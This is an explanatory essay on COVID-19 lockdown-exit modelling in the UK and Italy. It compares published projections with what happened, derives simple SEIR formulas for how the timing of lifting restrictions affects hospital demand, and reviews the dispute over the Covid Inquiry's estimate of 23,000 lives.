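In April 2020, Keeling and colleagues modelled the consequences of lifting the UK's lockdown. Their model divides infectious people into those with symptoms, whom testing could detect, and those without, who transmit at most half as much. They assumed no travel between UK regions and fitted the model to each region separately, using daily figures for hospital admissions, hospital beds, ICU beds and deaths.

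They then relaxed the restrictions on 7 May to one of five levels, from complete release to a full continuation of the lockdown, and removed any remaining restrictions at the end of 2020. (The levels are steps on the model's own scale of adherence, not values of c.) Complete release produced a peak of more than 4,000 deaths a day in late June, with nearly 10,000 patients in intensive care, about twice the surge capacity that Ferguson and colleagues had assumed for Great Britain. With more cautious relaxation, infections rose a little and hospitals stayed within capacity for the rest of the year.

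The two-year totals are more instructive than the summer peak.

| Policy | Deaths (range) | Period | ICU bed-days | Days of lockdown per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions at any time | 201,000 (145,000–238,000) | 2020 | 476,000 | 0 |
| Lockdown to the end of 2020 | 39,000 (36,000–42,000) | 2020 | 69,000 | 285 |
| Lockdown to the end of 2020, then no restrictions | 198,000 (131,000–234,000) | 2020–21 | 477,000 | 285 |
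| Lockdown for over-60s only from 7 May to the end of 2020, then no restrictions | 138,000 (111,000–165,000) | 2020–21 | 368,000 | 132 |

In the simulations, nine months of lockdown followed by complete release led to almost as many deaths as no lockdown at all, but most of them came a year later. The simple SEIR equations behave the same way. With R0 = 3 and no restrictions, 94% of the population eventually catches the virus. If a lockdown holds infections at 7% of the population and contact then returns fully to normal, the final share is 93%. The lockdown protects people from infection without making them immune, so they can still be infected when it ends.

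Among the scenarios that restricted everyone equally, the intermediate level gave the fewest deaths over the two years, about 152,000. The reason is that an unrestricted epidemic overshoots. With R0 = 3, infections start to fall once two-thirds of people are immune, but by then so many are infectious that the virus eventually infects 93% of the population. A slower wave overshoots less. In the table of contact levels, a wave at c = 0.6 ends with 30% of people still susceptible. If contact then returns to normal, Rt is 3 × 1 × 0.30 = 0.9, so there is no second wave, but only because a terrible 70% of the population has already caught the virus.

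The long lockdown would be pointless only if nothing useful could happen in the meantime. Keeling and colleagues modelled distancing measures alone, but they say that if a vaccine is coming, the best approach may be to extend the lockdown until mass vaccination. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020, just before the date when all restrictions end in their model. The difference between 39,000 and 198,000 deaths is therefore better read as the number of lives that depended on what replaced the lockdown.

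Two other assumptions bias the estimate of 198,000 in opposite directions. The model leaves out the extra deaths that occur when hospitals are full, which makes the estimate too low. It also assumes that people return to pre-pandemic levels of contact as soon as controls end and don't cut back even when thousands are dying each day, which probably makes the estimate too high.

### Releasing younger people first

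A long lockdown prevents people from becoming immune, so one option is to let those at least risk become immune first. Keeling and colleagues modelled this by releasing everyone below a cut-off age on 7 May and keeping older people in lockdown until the end of 2020. They varied the cut-off between 45 and 75.

Keeping everyone over 45 in lockdown gave the fewest deaths during 2020, but left so many people susceptible that a large second wave followed in 2021. Restricting only the over-70s led to a large wave in 2020 and none afterwards. Over both years, a cut-off age of 65 minimised deaths and a cut-off of 60 minimised hospital occupancy, though the differences near those ages were small.

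Shielding the over-60s saved some 60,000 lives compared with a lockdown for everyone followed by complete release, and it needed less than half as much lockdown per person. But 138,000 people still died, more than three times as many as in the first wave. Shielding also put heavy pressure on hospitals, because an uncontrolled epidemic among younger adults sends many of them to intensive care. ICU occupancy passed 4,000 under all but the broadest versions of the policy. The team doubted that confining one age group for months would be practical, ethical or politically acceptable.

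The results also depend on why few children appeared among confirmed cases, which was unknown in April 2020. Children may have seldom caught the virus, or they may have caught it without symptoms, and the available data fitted both explanations. If children were catching it without symptoms and passing it on, reopening schools would cause a much larger epidemic than if they were hard to infect. In every version of the model, however, restricting a single age group failed to stop the epidemic from growing.

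### A British model without a second wave

Another British group reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Keeling and colleagues. On 10 April, eleven days before the data in that study ended, Zhigljavsky, Whitaker and colleagues (2020) reported in *Comparison of different exit scenarios from the lock-down for COVID-19 epidemic* that continuing the lockdown beyond 13 April would achieve very little. They thought the epidemic would be almost over in July, and expected no second wave except in areas that had hardly had a first.

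They modelled a population of 3 million, about the size of inner London, and compared lifting the lockdown on 13 April with lifting it on 22 April. Expected deaths were 15,300 in the first case and 15,000 in the second. Four assumptions lie behind this result:

- By 23 March, 10% of people had already caught the virus, so that about 25% were infected or immune when the lockdown ended.
- The reproduction number was 1 during the lockdown.
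- It rose to 2 afterwards, below the original 2.5, because the public stayed somewhat careful for two or three months.
- People over 70 remained isolated, which cut their share of new infections to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Sensitivity tests show that the first assumption matters most. When the team reduced the share infected by 23 March to 5% or 3%, a second wave appeared about two months after the first, and its peak could be higher.

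The assumption of 10% was clearly too high for most of the UK. The estimate for the UK after its whole first wave was 7%, using the same 0.9% fatality rate as Zhigljavsky and colleagues. The assumption may not have been far off for London, which was hit harder than the country as a whole. The team warned against scaling the London deaths up to the whole country, but their conclusion about a general second wave went well beyond London.

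They also suggested that the true fatality rate might be five to ten times lower than 0.9%. The argument would then have held, because a lower fatality rate means that more people must have been infected to produce the same number of deaths. At a fifth of the rate, the British deaths would mean that 35% of people had been infected. Later evidence from Italy suggests a higher rate. De Natale, De Natale and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolution of Covid-19 in Italy after the Spring of 2020*, cite a national antibody survey that estimated around 1.5 million infections, or 2.5% of Italians, and calculate a fatality rate of about 2.3%.

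The second assumption explains why nine more days of lockdown seemed to achieve so little. If each case infects one other person, a lockdown only holds infections steady, so extending it has little benefit. But Jarvis and colleagues had already used a contact survey to estimate a reproduction number of 0.62. At that rate, nine more days would reduce infections by more than a third.

Even if its assumptions are accepted, the forecast of "no second wave" is less reassuring than it sounds, because the first wave would have continued after the lockdown. With a quarter of people immune and a reproduction number of 2 before allowing for immunity, Rt after lifting is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, so infections grow. Dividing the projected deaths by the assumed fatality rates gives about 64% of the modelled population infected by the end, compared with 25% when the lockdown was lifted. That is well over a million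 people in inner London alone.

In September and October 2020, cases, hospital admissions and deaths rose again across the UK.

### What happened in Italy

In Italy, the main difficulty for modellers was the contact rate, c, rather than the susceptible share. Bollon and colleagues chose values for Rt instead of calculating it from contacts and immunity. They used these values to project the number of infected people from 18 April onwards, then fed the projections into a hospital model.

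The first scenario is an intermittent lockdown. Rt stays at 0.9 through April, the government lifts the lockdown for May, and Rt rises to 1.3 after a two-week delay. A new lockdown from 31 May brings it back to 0.9. ICU demand peaks in early July at 61% of its April maximum (95% confidence interval 40% to 81%), while ward demand reaches 133%.

In the second scenario, restrictions ease gradually from 1 May, with Rt rising by 0.1 every 30 days until it reaches 1.3. By the end of August, ICU demand is at 95% of the April peak (71% to 121%) and ward demand is at 237%, and both are still rising. The slow reopening is worse than the abrupt one because it doesn't include a return to lockdown.

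The table converts these percentages into numbers of beds and lists them next to the civil protection counts compiled by Buzzetti (2021) in *L'andamento dell'epidemia COVID-19 in ITALIA*. The figures for 1 September come from Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus fine agosto*.

| | ICU beds | Ward beds |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 peak | 4,068 | 29,010 |
| Intermittent lockdown, projected for early July | about 2,500 | about 38,600 |
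| Actual, 4 July | 71 | 940 |
| Gradual relaxation, projected for end of August | about 3,900 | about 68,800 |
| Actual, 1 September | 107 | 1,380 |
| Actual, 21 November | 3,758 | 34,063 |

The intermittent scenario can't be fairly tested because Italy did not impose a new lockdown at the end of May. The gradual scenario is close to what the government did. The government reopened selected industries on 4 May and lifted most restrictions on 18 May, and De Natale and colleagues date the complete reopening to 3 June. If anything, this was faster than a gradual relaxation over four months. Yet the gradual scenario's projection for intensive care was about 36 times too high.

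Italy's second wave came in the autumn. ICU occupancy had fallen to a low of around 40 in the second half of July, according to Reuters. Between 3 October and 7 November it rose from 297 to 2,634, doubling about every 11 days. It peaked at 3,848 on 25 November, according to ANSA's *Covid:29,000 infections, Italy passes 1.5 mn case mark* (2020). In AP's *Italian hospitals face breaking point in fall virus surge* (2020), an intensive care chief in Varese had expected his hospital to break at 300 COVID-19 patients, but it had 500.

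That November peak is 95% of the April one, the same percentage that Bollon and colleagues had projected for the end of August. But their projection was wrong about more than the date. Their curve was still rising when it reached 95%, and their ward figure was about twice what Italy saw in November.

### Which assumption failed

Marziano, Guzzetta and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective analysis of the Italian exit strategy from COVID-19 lockdown*, fitted an age-structured model to daily hospital admissions up to 30 September. They estimated that Rt was between 0.5 and 0.7 from 4 to 18 May, lower than the value of about 1 that Bollon and colleagues had assumed. Rt then rose slowly and was only slightly above 1 by mid-September.

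These small differences compound. Marziano and colleagues took the average time from one infection to the next as 6.6 days. At that pace, two weeks at an Rt of 0.6 cut infections by about two-thirds, while two weeks at 1.0 leave them unchanged. In the gradual scenario, Rt rises from 1.0 in May to 1.3 in August, which multiplies infections about elevenfold. In reality, new cases detected each week fell from about 14,000 at the end of April to under 1,300 in early July.

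Bollon and colleagues also ignored the depletion of susceptible people, but this caused little error because Marziano and colleagues estimated that fewer than 5% of Italians had caught the virus by the end of September.

A third assumption, that the share of cases needing a bed would stay the same, is harder to judge. De Natale and colleagues found that the ratio of ICU patients to known active cases fell from 5.9% in April to 0.33% in August. At the April ratio, the 24,156 active cases on 29 August would have meant about 1,430 patients in intensive care, but there were 79.

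Most of that fall probably reflects better testing and younger cases. Marziano and colleagues estimated that Italy detected 9% of infections up to the end of June and about 25% over the summer. Their model also reproduced both spring and summer admissions with a constant risk of hospitalisation, which would be difficult if the disease had become 18 times milder. A ratio of patients to detected cases therefore becomes inaccurate when testing changes, even if the ratio of patients to infections stays the same.

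Other groups made the same kind of error about Rt. Faranda and Alberti (2020), in *Modelling the second wave of COVID-19 infections in France and Italy*, used an SEIR model with rates that fluctuate randomly each day, and ran each scenario 30 times. A full return to normal gave a peak in early July in both countries. Keeping mobility at about half its normal level delayed the peak to late August, with about 40 million people infected in Italy. There was no second wave only when the reproduction number was near 1. The actual summer looked most like this scenario, although Italy and France had both lifted their lockdowns.

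Faranda and Alberti also found a sharp change from no wave to a clear second wave at a reproduction number of around 1.5. This is consistent with the threshold of 1 because their number doesn't account for immunity. On average, their simulated first wave had infected about 10 million Italians, a sixth of the population, so a value of 1.2 corresponds to an Rt of 1. Infections grow very slowly just above that value. The real population had much less immunity than the simulated one, so real infections would start growing at a lower value.

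*The geography of COVID-19 spread in Italy* did better, setting out three scenarios with data up to 1 May. Its baseline matched national hospital admissions through mid-June, though it was too high for some regions, notably Piedmont. So a reasonable projection was possible with the information available at the time, at least for the first six weeks.

### Why contacts did not return to normal

When a government lifts a lockdown, people can choose whether to meet. Keeling and colleagues admitted that they had little idea whether people would stay cautious or meet more than usual, so they assumed a return to normal.

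The modelled scenario of lockdown until the end of 2020 gave 39,000 deaths in the UK. The country eased its restrictions in stages from May onwards, and by 1 August it had recorded 41,265 deaths. Easing had therefore added few deaths by then, if any, which suggests that people had not gone back to their old lives.

The Italian evidence is more direct. Marziano and colleagues split c into the number of contacts people have and the chance that a contact transmits the virus. They took the number of contacts from mobility data, records of workplace attendance and school closures, and estimated the chance of transmission by fitting the model. From 4 May, the chance of transmission per contact was 44% lower than before Italy detected its first cases (95% confidence interval 36% to 52%). They attribute this drop to masks, hygiene in shops and bars, and contact tracing, which works better when there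 are few cases to trace.

A 44% reduction in transmission per contact would not have been enough by itself to keep Rt below 1. With R0 = 3 and 95% of people susceptible, it lowers Rt only to 1.6. To bring Rt below 1, contacts also have to stay below about 63% of normal. Italy managed this over the summer because schools were closed until 14 September and many people kept working from home. Marziano and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Italy had kept the lower transmission per contact but restored all contacts at school, at work and elsewhere on 4 May. The median result was 57,000 ICU admissions by the end of September.

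Voluntary caution therefore explains only part of why the epidemic stayed small over the summer. Employers and health authorities also helped reduce transmission, as did the law, which kept schools closed after the lockdown ended. The model cannot separate these effects. The best sign that people acted without orders is that transmission per contact fell by about 30% soon after Italy found its first local case on 21 February, more than two weeks before the national lockdown. Local restrictions contributed to this fall too.

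The effects of previous infection and caution are also hard to tell apart. Bergamo, one of the worst-hit provinces in the spring, has about a ninth of Lombardy's population but had only 2.8% of the region's new cases at the November peak, according to *Bergamo and Covid-19*. Across Lombardy, towns where excess deaths in the first wave were at least 0.5% of the population had 216 cases per 100,000 people in September and October, compared with 654 in towns where excess deaths were 0.1% to 0.2%. Immunity must explain part of the difference, but people in the worst-hit towns may also have been more careful in the autumn because they had seen so many deaths.

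When Rt is close to 1, a small difference in immunity can determine whether infections grow or shrink. Marziano and colleagues estimated that 11% of people in Lombardy were immune in May, compared with 1% in Campania. With R0 = 3, the contact level at which infections start to grow is only slightly higher in Lombardy (0.37) than in Campania (0.34). But if contact is the same in both regions and Rt is 1.05 in Campania, it is 0.94 in Lombardy, so infections grow in Campania and shrink in Lombardy.

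The caution did not last. Rt rose slowly all summer, although the last big legal change had come in early June, and it was already above 1 when the schools reopened. By then, mobility data showed that Italians had resumed almost all their contacts outside home, work and school. Contact tracing also becomes less effective as cases multiply, because the tracers run out of time. So c drifts up while hospitals have few COVID-19 patients and may fall again once they fill, whereas in most of the scenarios it jumps to a new level on the reopening date and stays there.

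Keeling and colleagues later changed their model to let the effect of restrictions vary from week to week. They could then measure changes in behaviour soon after they happened, but to project the coming months they still had to guess what people would do next.

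## How much the date of lifting matters

A government chooses when a lockdown ends, though it cannot dictate how people behave afterwards. In a simple model, a few lines of algebra give the effect of waiting another week or two.

Suppose that infections fall at a rate d per day during the lockdown and grow at a rate g per day once it ends, on day t1:

```
until t1:   I(t) = I0 exp(−d t)
after t1:   I(t) = I0 exp(−d t1) exp(g (t − t1))
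```

To find the day on which infections reach a given level X, for instance the level that will fill the last ICU bed, set I(t) equal to X and solve for t:

t = t1 (1 + d/g) + ln(X/I0)/g

The lifting date appears only in the first term, so lifting D days later delays the day infections reach level X by D(1 + d/g) days. The wait itself accounts for D of these days, and infections take the other D × d/g days to return to their level before the wait. Admissions and occupied beds follow infections after a lag, so they shift by the same number of days.

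If infections halve every 21 days during the lockdown (d = 0.033) and double every 14 days afterwards (g = 0.05), a two-week delay postpones demand by 14 × 1.66 = 23 days. A hospital manager may care more about how many beds she will need on a fixed date, such as 1 October. With the delay, infections will have had 14 more days to fall and 14 fewer to grow by that date, so demand is multiplied by exp(−(d + g)D), which reduces it to 31% of what it would have been.

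Both results depend on how much contacts rise after the lockdown. In the table, d stays at 0.033 and the delay at 14 days, and the growth rates come from the SEIR calculations for an R0 of 3 and a population that is 93% susceptible.

| Contact level after lifting | Doubling time | Postponement of demand | Demand on a fixed later date, as a share of demand without the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 49 days | 47 days | 52% |
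| 0.6 | 9 days | 20 days | 22% |
| 0.8 | 6 days | 18 days | 11% |
| 1.0 | 4 days | 17 days | 6% |

Extending lockdown by two weeks gives hospitals nearly seven weeks of extra time if a cautious reopening follows, but only 17 days if life returns fully to normal. If the lockdown only holds infections steady, as Zhigljavsky and colleagues assumed, d is zero and hospitals gain exactly two weeks.

### Why a delay alone barely lowers the peak

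These formulas apply only while the new wave is small. Once it has infected enough people to slow its own growth, the relevant quantity is the height of the peak, for which the SIR equations also give a formula.

Write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares of the population, and R for R0 × c, the reproduction number before allowing for immunity. Dividing the equation for infected people by the equation for susceptible people removes time from the problem:

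di/ds = −1 + 1/(R s)

Integrating this shows that i + s − ln(s)/R keeps the same value throughout the wave. Infections peak when R × s has fallen to 1, so that s = 1/R. If the wave starts from the shares s0 and i0, the peak is

i at the peak = i0 + s0 − (1 + ln(R s0))/R

The formula also holds for the SEIR model if i includes people in the latent stage.

At a contact level of 0.6, R = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If 93% of the population is susceptible and the government lifts the lockdown when 0.1% of people are infected, 8.9% are infected at the peak. If it waits three more weeks, until 0.05% are infected, the peak is still 8.9%. The starting level enters the formula only as i0, so halving it lowers the peak by 0.05 percentage points. The wave comes about a month later, but in a country of 60 million, 5.3 million people are still infected at the peak.

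A delay lowers the peak only if something else changes in the meantime. Vaccination is the most powerful candidate because it reduces the susceptible share, s0. If s0 falls from 93% to 80% before the lockdown ends, the peak drops from 8.9% to 4.2%. Contact tracing or warmer weather can reduce R, and a fall from 1.8 to 1.6 lowers the peak to 5.7%. With better treatment and extra beds, a smaller share of patients dies, as happened in England's second wave, but the number of infections stays the same.

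Lifting restrictions later can also make things worse if it postpones a wave from summer to winter, when people may meet indoors more and hospitals may already be busy.

*The effect of control strategies to reduce social mixing*, by Prem, Liu and colleagues (2020), was an early study of lifting dates and found that lifting later mostly postponed infections. The team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built an age-structured SEIR model of Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. They simulated a return to work starting in early March or early April 2020. A quarter of the workforce went back for the first two weeks and half for the next two, and then all workplaces and schools reopened.

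When lockdown was lifted in March, a second peak came in late August. Lifting it a month later delayed that peak by two months. By the formula above, the peak moves by twice the delay in lifting when d equals g, so infections in this model must have fallen under lockdown about as fast as they later grew.

Compared with no restrictions, keeping them until April reduced infections by 92% up to mid-2020 but by only 24% up to the end of the year. The second figure is very uncertain. The middle half of the 200 simulations ran from 13% to 90%, largely because the team drew R0 from a wide range, and R0 strongly affects when the wave arrives. These results assume that people stay infectious for seven days. If they stay infectious for three, restrictions lifted in March already prevented around 30% of cases among schoolchildren and older people, so there was less reason to wait.

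Prem and colleagues used a deterministic model, in which the number of infected people can fall to a tiny fraction of one and then rise again, so no lockdown in such a model, however long, can end the epidemic. In a real city, an outbreak with only a few cases left can die out, or contact tracers may be able to contain it. Wuhan reopened on 8 April 2020 and had no second wave that year.

### Four weeks in the summer of 2021

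In England in 2021, delaying the last step of reopening gave the government time to vaccinate more people. The government had planned to lift the third lockdown in four steps. Schools reopened on 8 March, shops and outdoor hospitality on 12 April, and indoor hospitality on 17 May. The last restrictions were to end on 21 June, but the government postponed this step to 19 July because the delta variant was spreading.

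Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues (2021) at Imperial College London estimated the effect of those four weeks in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*. They first fitted a single-variant compartmental model to deaths, admissions, occupied beds, and antibody and infection surveys up to 8 March. They then added delta as a second variant that competed with alpha for the same susceptible people, and fitted this version to data from the following months. They estimated that delta spread 76% more easily than alpha, based on how fast its share of sequenced cases rose (95% credible interval 69% to 83%; a credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval). They also assumed that delta made hospital admission 1.85 times as likely and that an earlier infection with another variant gave between 75% and 100% protection against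 delta.

By 21 June, 82% of adults had received one vaccine dose and 60% had received two. That was enough to keep Rt below 1 for alpha but not for delta. According to the model, lifting restrictions on the original date would have caused no substantial wave if delta had not arrived.

In the main scenario, contacts rose gradually over the 11 weeks after the last step, to 70% above their late-spring level. Lifting restrictions on 21 June then led to a peak of 3,900 hospital admissions a day (1,500 to 5,700), and lifting them on 19 July led to a peak of 1,400 (700 to 1,700). The difference is more certain than it looks from the slightly overlapping ranges, because both projections depend on the same unknowns, such as how well the vaccines work. The later date gave a smaller wave in every scenario the team tried.

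In those four weeks, the health service gave 2.8 million first doses and 3.8 million second doses. These could cut a peak by almost two-thirds, which may seem surprising in a country of about 56 million where most adults had already had a dose. The team's central assumptions were that one dose of either main vaccine gave 33% protection against infection with delta, and that two doses gave 58% for AstraZeneca and 85% for Pfizer. On those assumptions, the new first doses were equivalent to protecting 0.9 million people completely, and the second doses to protecting between 1 million and 2 million more, depending on the vaccine. Together that is 3% to 5% of the population. This figure is rough because some of these people were already immune from an infection, while the vaccines also made those who did get infected less likely to pass the virus on.

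A few more percentage points of vaccination matter a great deal when Rt is only a little above 1. If, for illustration, half of the population is susceptible to delta and Rt after lifting would be 1.3, the peak formula gives 1.4% of people infected at the height of the wave. Effectively vaccinating another 4% of the population lowers Rt to 1.2 and the peak to 0.7%. Near the threshold, the height of the peak is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between Rt and 1, so a small reduction in Rt causes a proportionally much larger reduction in the beds needed.

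Second doses also protected people who caught the virus anyway. In the central assumptions, a second AstraZeneca dose raises protection against severe disease from 80% to 90%, which halves the remaining risk. A second Pfizer dose raises it from 85% to 95%, which cuts the remaining risk by two-thirds.

Lifting four weeks later reduced deaths between 21 June 2021 and 1 June 2022 by about 20%, much less than it reduced the peak load on hospitals. Part of the reason is that a smaller wave also lasts longer. In the illustration above, the extra vaccination cuts the peak by more than half but total infections by only a third.

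The assumptions mattered more for deaths than the date did. With the June date, total deaths ranged from 13,400 in the most optimistic scenario to 40,600 in the most pessimistic. To find out which assumptions were responsible, Sonabend and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory. It divides the variation in the results among the inputs by averaging the effect of each input over every order in which a modeller could introduce them. The four inputs ranked as follows:

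1. How much people mixed after the restrictions ended.
2. How well the vaccines worked against delta.
3. How well an earlier infection with another variant protected against delta.
4. How quickly immunity from infection faded, which affected the number of infections but hardly changed admissions or deaths.

The first item is the same unknown that had made the Italian projections wrong a year earlier, and it caused problems again in July. Transmission rose sharply in the first half of the month, and the groups advising the government attributed this to a delayed effect of reopening indoor hospitality in May. Cases peaked on 15 July and then halved within two weeks. Sonabend and colleagues concluded that the rise had probably come from people, especially young men, gathering to watch the European football championship.

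Small changes in assumed vaccine effectiveness against death have large effects because nearly everyone at high risk was vaccinated, so most of the projected deaths were among fully vaccinated people aged 75 and over. A vaccine that prevents 98% of deaths leaves 2 in every 100, and one that prevents 95% leaves 5. That difference is within the error of most vaccine studies, but it more than doubles the deaths in this group.

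Admissions and deaths up to 16 September matched the projections for the July date, and contacts had risen gradually, as in the main scenario. This supports the model but can't confirm the projected peak of 3,900 for a June reopening, which never happened. If people had gone straight back to meeting each other, the delay would have prevented considerably more admissions and deaths. The team left out booster doses, the vaccination of under-18s and any return of restrictions, all of which could have made the autumn wave smaller than projected.

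### When to hold a four-week lockdown

In the autumn of 2020, infections in England were rising and no vaccine was available yet. The government put regions into three tiers of local restrictions in October, then announced a national lockdown from 5 November to 2 December. Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021) modelled this decision while ministers were making it, in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*.

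The team fitted an age-structured compartmental model to each of England's seven health service regions. Since admissions and deaths respond to a lockdown only after weeks, they estimated its effect from mobile phone data and a continuing survey of contacts. Wales and Northern Ireland had already begun short lockdowns in October, so the team measured how much less people moved about there and applied the same reduction to England. These are their central projections for 1 October 2020 to 31 March 2021:

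| Policy | Hospital admissions | Deaths | Peak ICU beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiers and no lockdown | 280,000 | 58,500 | 5,000 |
| Tiers only | 238,000 | 48,600 | 3,900 |
| Tiers and a four-week lockdown as in Wales, schools open | 186,000 | 36,800 | 2,670 |
| Tiers and a four-week lockdown as in Wales, schools closed | 157,000 | 30,300 | 2,590 |

Davies and colleagues then varied the start of the lockdown, with schools open, from four weeks before 5 November to two weeks after it. An earlier lockdown saved more lives up to the end of January. But by the end of March, the scenarios with an earlier lockdown had more total deaths, and the best time to start was early to mid-November.

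A four-week lockdown replaces 28 days of growth with 28 days of decline. If the growth rate is the same before and after it, a lockdown in October and one in November lead to the same number of infections on a given day in March. But an earlier lockdown prevents more infections in the meantime, so more people are still susceptible when it ends. The virus then spreads faster and has more time to do so before the end of March.

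The best date therefore depends on when one stops counting, and on the assumption that the government does nothing more when infections rise again. The team doubted that any government would fail to respond. They also pointed out that a vaccine shortens the period that matters, which strengthens the case for acting early. If a wave had been postponed from January to March 2021, many of the oldest people would have been vaccinated by the time it came.

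Longer lockdowns reduced deaths further but lowered peak pressure on hospitals by less and less. In the table, closing schools as well would have saved another 6,500 lives but lowered the peak in intensive care by only 80 beds. Many of the patients in those beds had presumably caught the virus before 5 November, so lowering the peak requires an earlier lockdown.

A temporary lockdown also achieves less when infections return quickly. The four-week lockdown prevented 52,000 admissions in the main scenario, about a fifth of the total. In a scenario where people mixed more in winter and immunity faded, it prevented 31,000, or 9%. The effect also varied by region. In the model, Rt stayed below 1 in the North West after the lockdown ended because so many people there had already caught the virus, but it rose above 1 again in most other regions.

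At the end of November, the team estimated from people's actual behaviour that the English lockdown had reduced Rt by about 22% (95% credible interval 15% to 29%). They had assumed 32%, based on Wales, where the rules were similar. Their updated projections therefore had more admissions and deaths, and smaller differences between the possible dates. They had also done the work before the alpha variant was identified. Alpha drove a severe winter wave and a third lockdown from 5 January 2021, so the November date was never tested in a winter like the one they had modelled.

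### Starting earlier compared with ending later

In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) fitted a single-variant model to data from 2020, then reran it with different start and end dates for the first English lockdown, which ran from 23 March to 11 May. Sonabend and colleagues later extended this model. It has separate compartments for care homes, where 28% of COVID-19 deaths had occurred by 1 August 2020.

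They estimate that the first wave caused 48,600 deaths up to 1 July. Starting the lockdown one week earlier would have reduced this to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), and starting it one week later would have raised it to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). The table compares these results with those for the end date.

| Change to the first lockdown | Central change in deaths | Counted up to |
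|---|---|---|
| Start one week earlier | 23,000 fewer | 1 July 2020 |
| Start one week later | 84,200 more | 1 July 2020 |
| End two weeks earlier | 9,400 more (from 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more) | 2 December 2020 |
| End two weeks later | 8,300 fewer (1,100 to 14,100 fewer) | 2 December 2020 |

Per week, starting the lockdown earlier would have saved more than five times as many lives as ending it later. Knock and colleagues explain that interrupting exponential growth does far more than extending a lockdown already in place. Each day of delay in mid-March added more new infections than the day before, whereas by mid-May there were few infections left to prevent. People also resumed their contacts slowly, and Rt was not above 1 in every region until mid-August, so two more weeks of lockdown would mostly have covered a period when infections were falling anyway.

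The comparison slightly overstates the importance of the start date, because the autumn wave had only begun by 2 December. England had recorded just over 66,000 deaths by then, roughly 17,000 of them after 1 July. The 8,300 figure is large relative to those 17,000, but some of the 8,300 deaths would have been avoided in May and June, and others would only have been delayed until after 2 December.

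An earlier start can also make the lockdown shorter. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate study from 2022, simulated starting both voluntary distancing and lockdown in England a week earlier. Confirmed cases up to 1 June fell by 74% and total deaths by about 34,000. Full lockdown needed to last 35 days instead of 69 to bring cases down to the level actually seen on 1 June.

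The exponential formulas reproduce these results quite well. At the British growth rate before the lockdown, 0.2 per day, one week less of growth leaves exp(−1.4), or 25%, of the infections, a reduction of 75%. Starting D days earlier also shortens the lockdown by D × (growth rate before the lockdown)/d days, because infections have less far to fall. If infections halve every 18 days, starting seven days earlier makes the lockdown about 36 days shorter. Knock and colleagues' estimate of 23,000 is the more cautious of the two, since it corresponds to infections slightly less than doubling during the week.

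All of this assumes that infections were growing until the lockdown began. *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) disputed that. Wood and Wit rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model, whose simplest version has 684 compartments per region. The original allows the trend in transmission to change only on selected dates, mostly those of government announcements. Wood and Wit let it change smoothly at any time and altered two of the assumed delays between infection and hospital. In their version, Rt was probably below 1 some days before each of the first two lockdowns. They concluded that the model gives no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died if the lockdowns had begun on other dates.

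If Wood and Wit are right, the voluntary measures of 16 March produced much of the effect that Knock and colleagues attribute to the lockdown a week later, though Wood and Wit did not argue that lockdowns had no effect. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, offers some support for the general point. It found that bringing lockdowns forward by one or two weeks would have reduced hospital admissions over the next 50 days in most cases. The exception was bringing the second lockdown forward by one week, which had an unclear effect. Contacts had already been falling before that lockdown started.

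### The 23,000 deaths in the Covid-19 Inquiry

Knock and colleagues' estimate became politically important in November 2025, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on government decisions during the pandemic. The executive summary said that "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* said "modelling shows".

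Critics objected at once. A columnist in UnHerd (2025) disputed the figure and also denied that lockdowns had saved lives, a much broader claim than one about a single week. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (2026), Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact.

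The Office for Statistics Regulation agreed with part of this. In a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, its director general, Ed Humpherson, wrote that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the result. The result is uncertain even if the model is right, because subtracting the two ends of the credible interval from 48,600 gives anything from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved.

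His second criticism concerned what the number measures. Neil Ferguson, a co-author of the study who had given evidence to the Inquiry, confirmed to the regulator that the simulation started both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore the estimated number of lives saved if the government had asked people to stay apart on 9 March and ordered them to on 16 March. The Inquiry had described a scenario in which only the order came earlier. That would presumably have saved fewer lives, and many fewer if Wood and Wit are right about the voluntary measures. The published paper had not spelled out that both dates were moved, so the Inquiry's mistake was easy to make.

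The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied the same day. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, he accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the main report had said more carefully that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He stood by the Inquiry's finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, because it rested on all the evidence and not on one model. He replied that the clarification on the voluntary measures did not change the position.

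That defence is reasonable about the direction of the effect. While infections are growing, earlier action prevents deaths in the weeks that follow, which can be shown algebraically without relying on a particular model. The Inquiry also found that if the voluntary measures had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary, which fits the study that projected 35 days instead of 69. But the exact figure of 23,000 depends on the model and on the date when the count ends.

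The count ends on 1 July 2020. The Inquiry did not suggest that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic, as the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* (2025) pointed out. Knock and colleagues warned in 2021 that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune by the autumn. The government could have prevented that wave by bringing forward its autumn restrictions as well.

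## Reimposing restrictions when intensive care fills

A government that announces a reopening date months ahead relies on a projection that may be wrong. It can instead announce that restrictions will return when the number of patients in intensive care passes a threshold and end when that number has fallen far enough.

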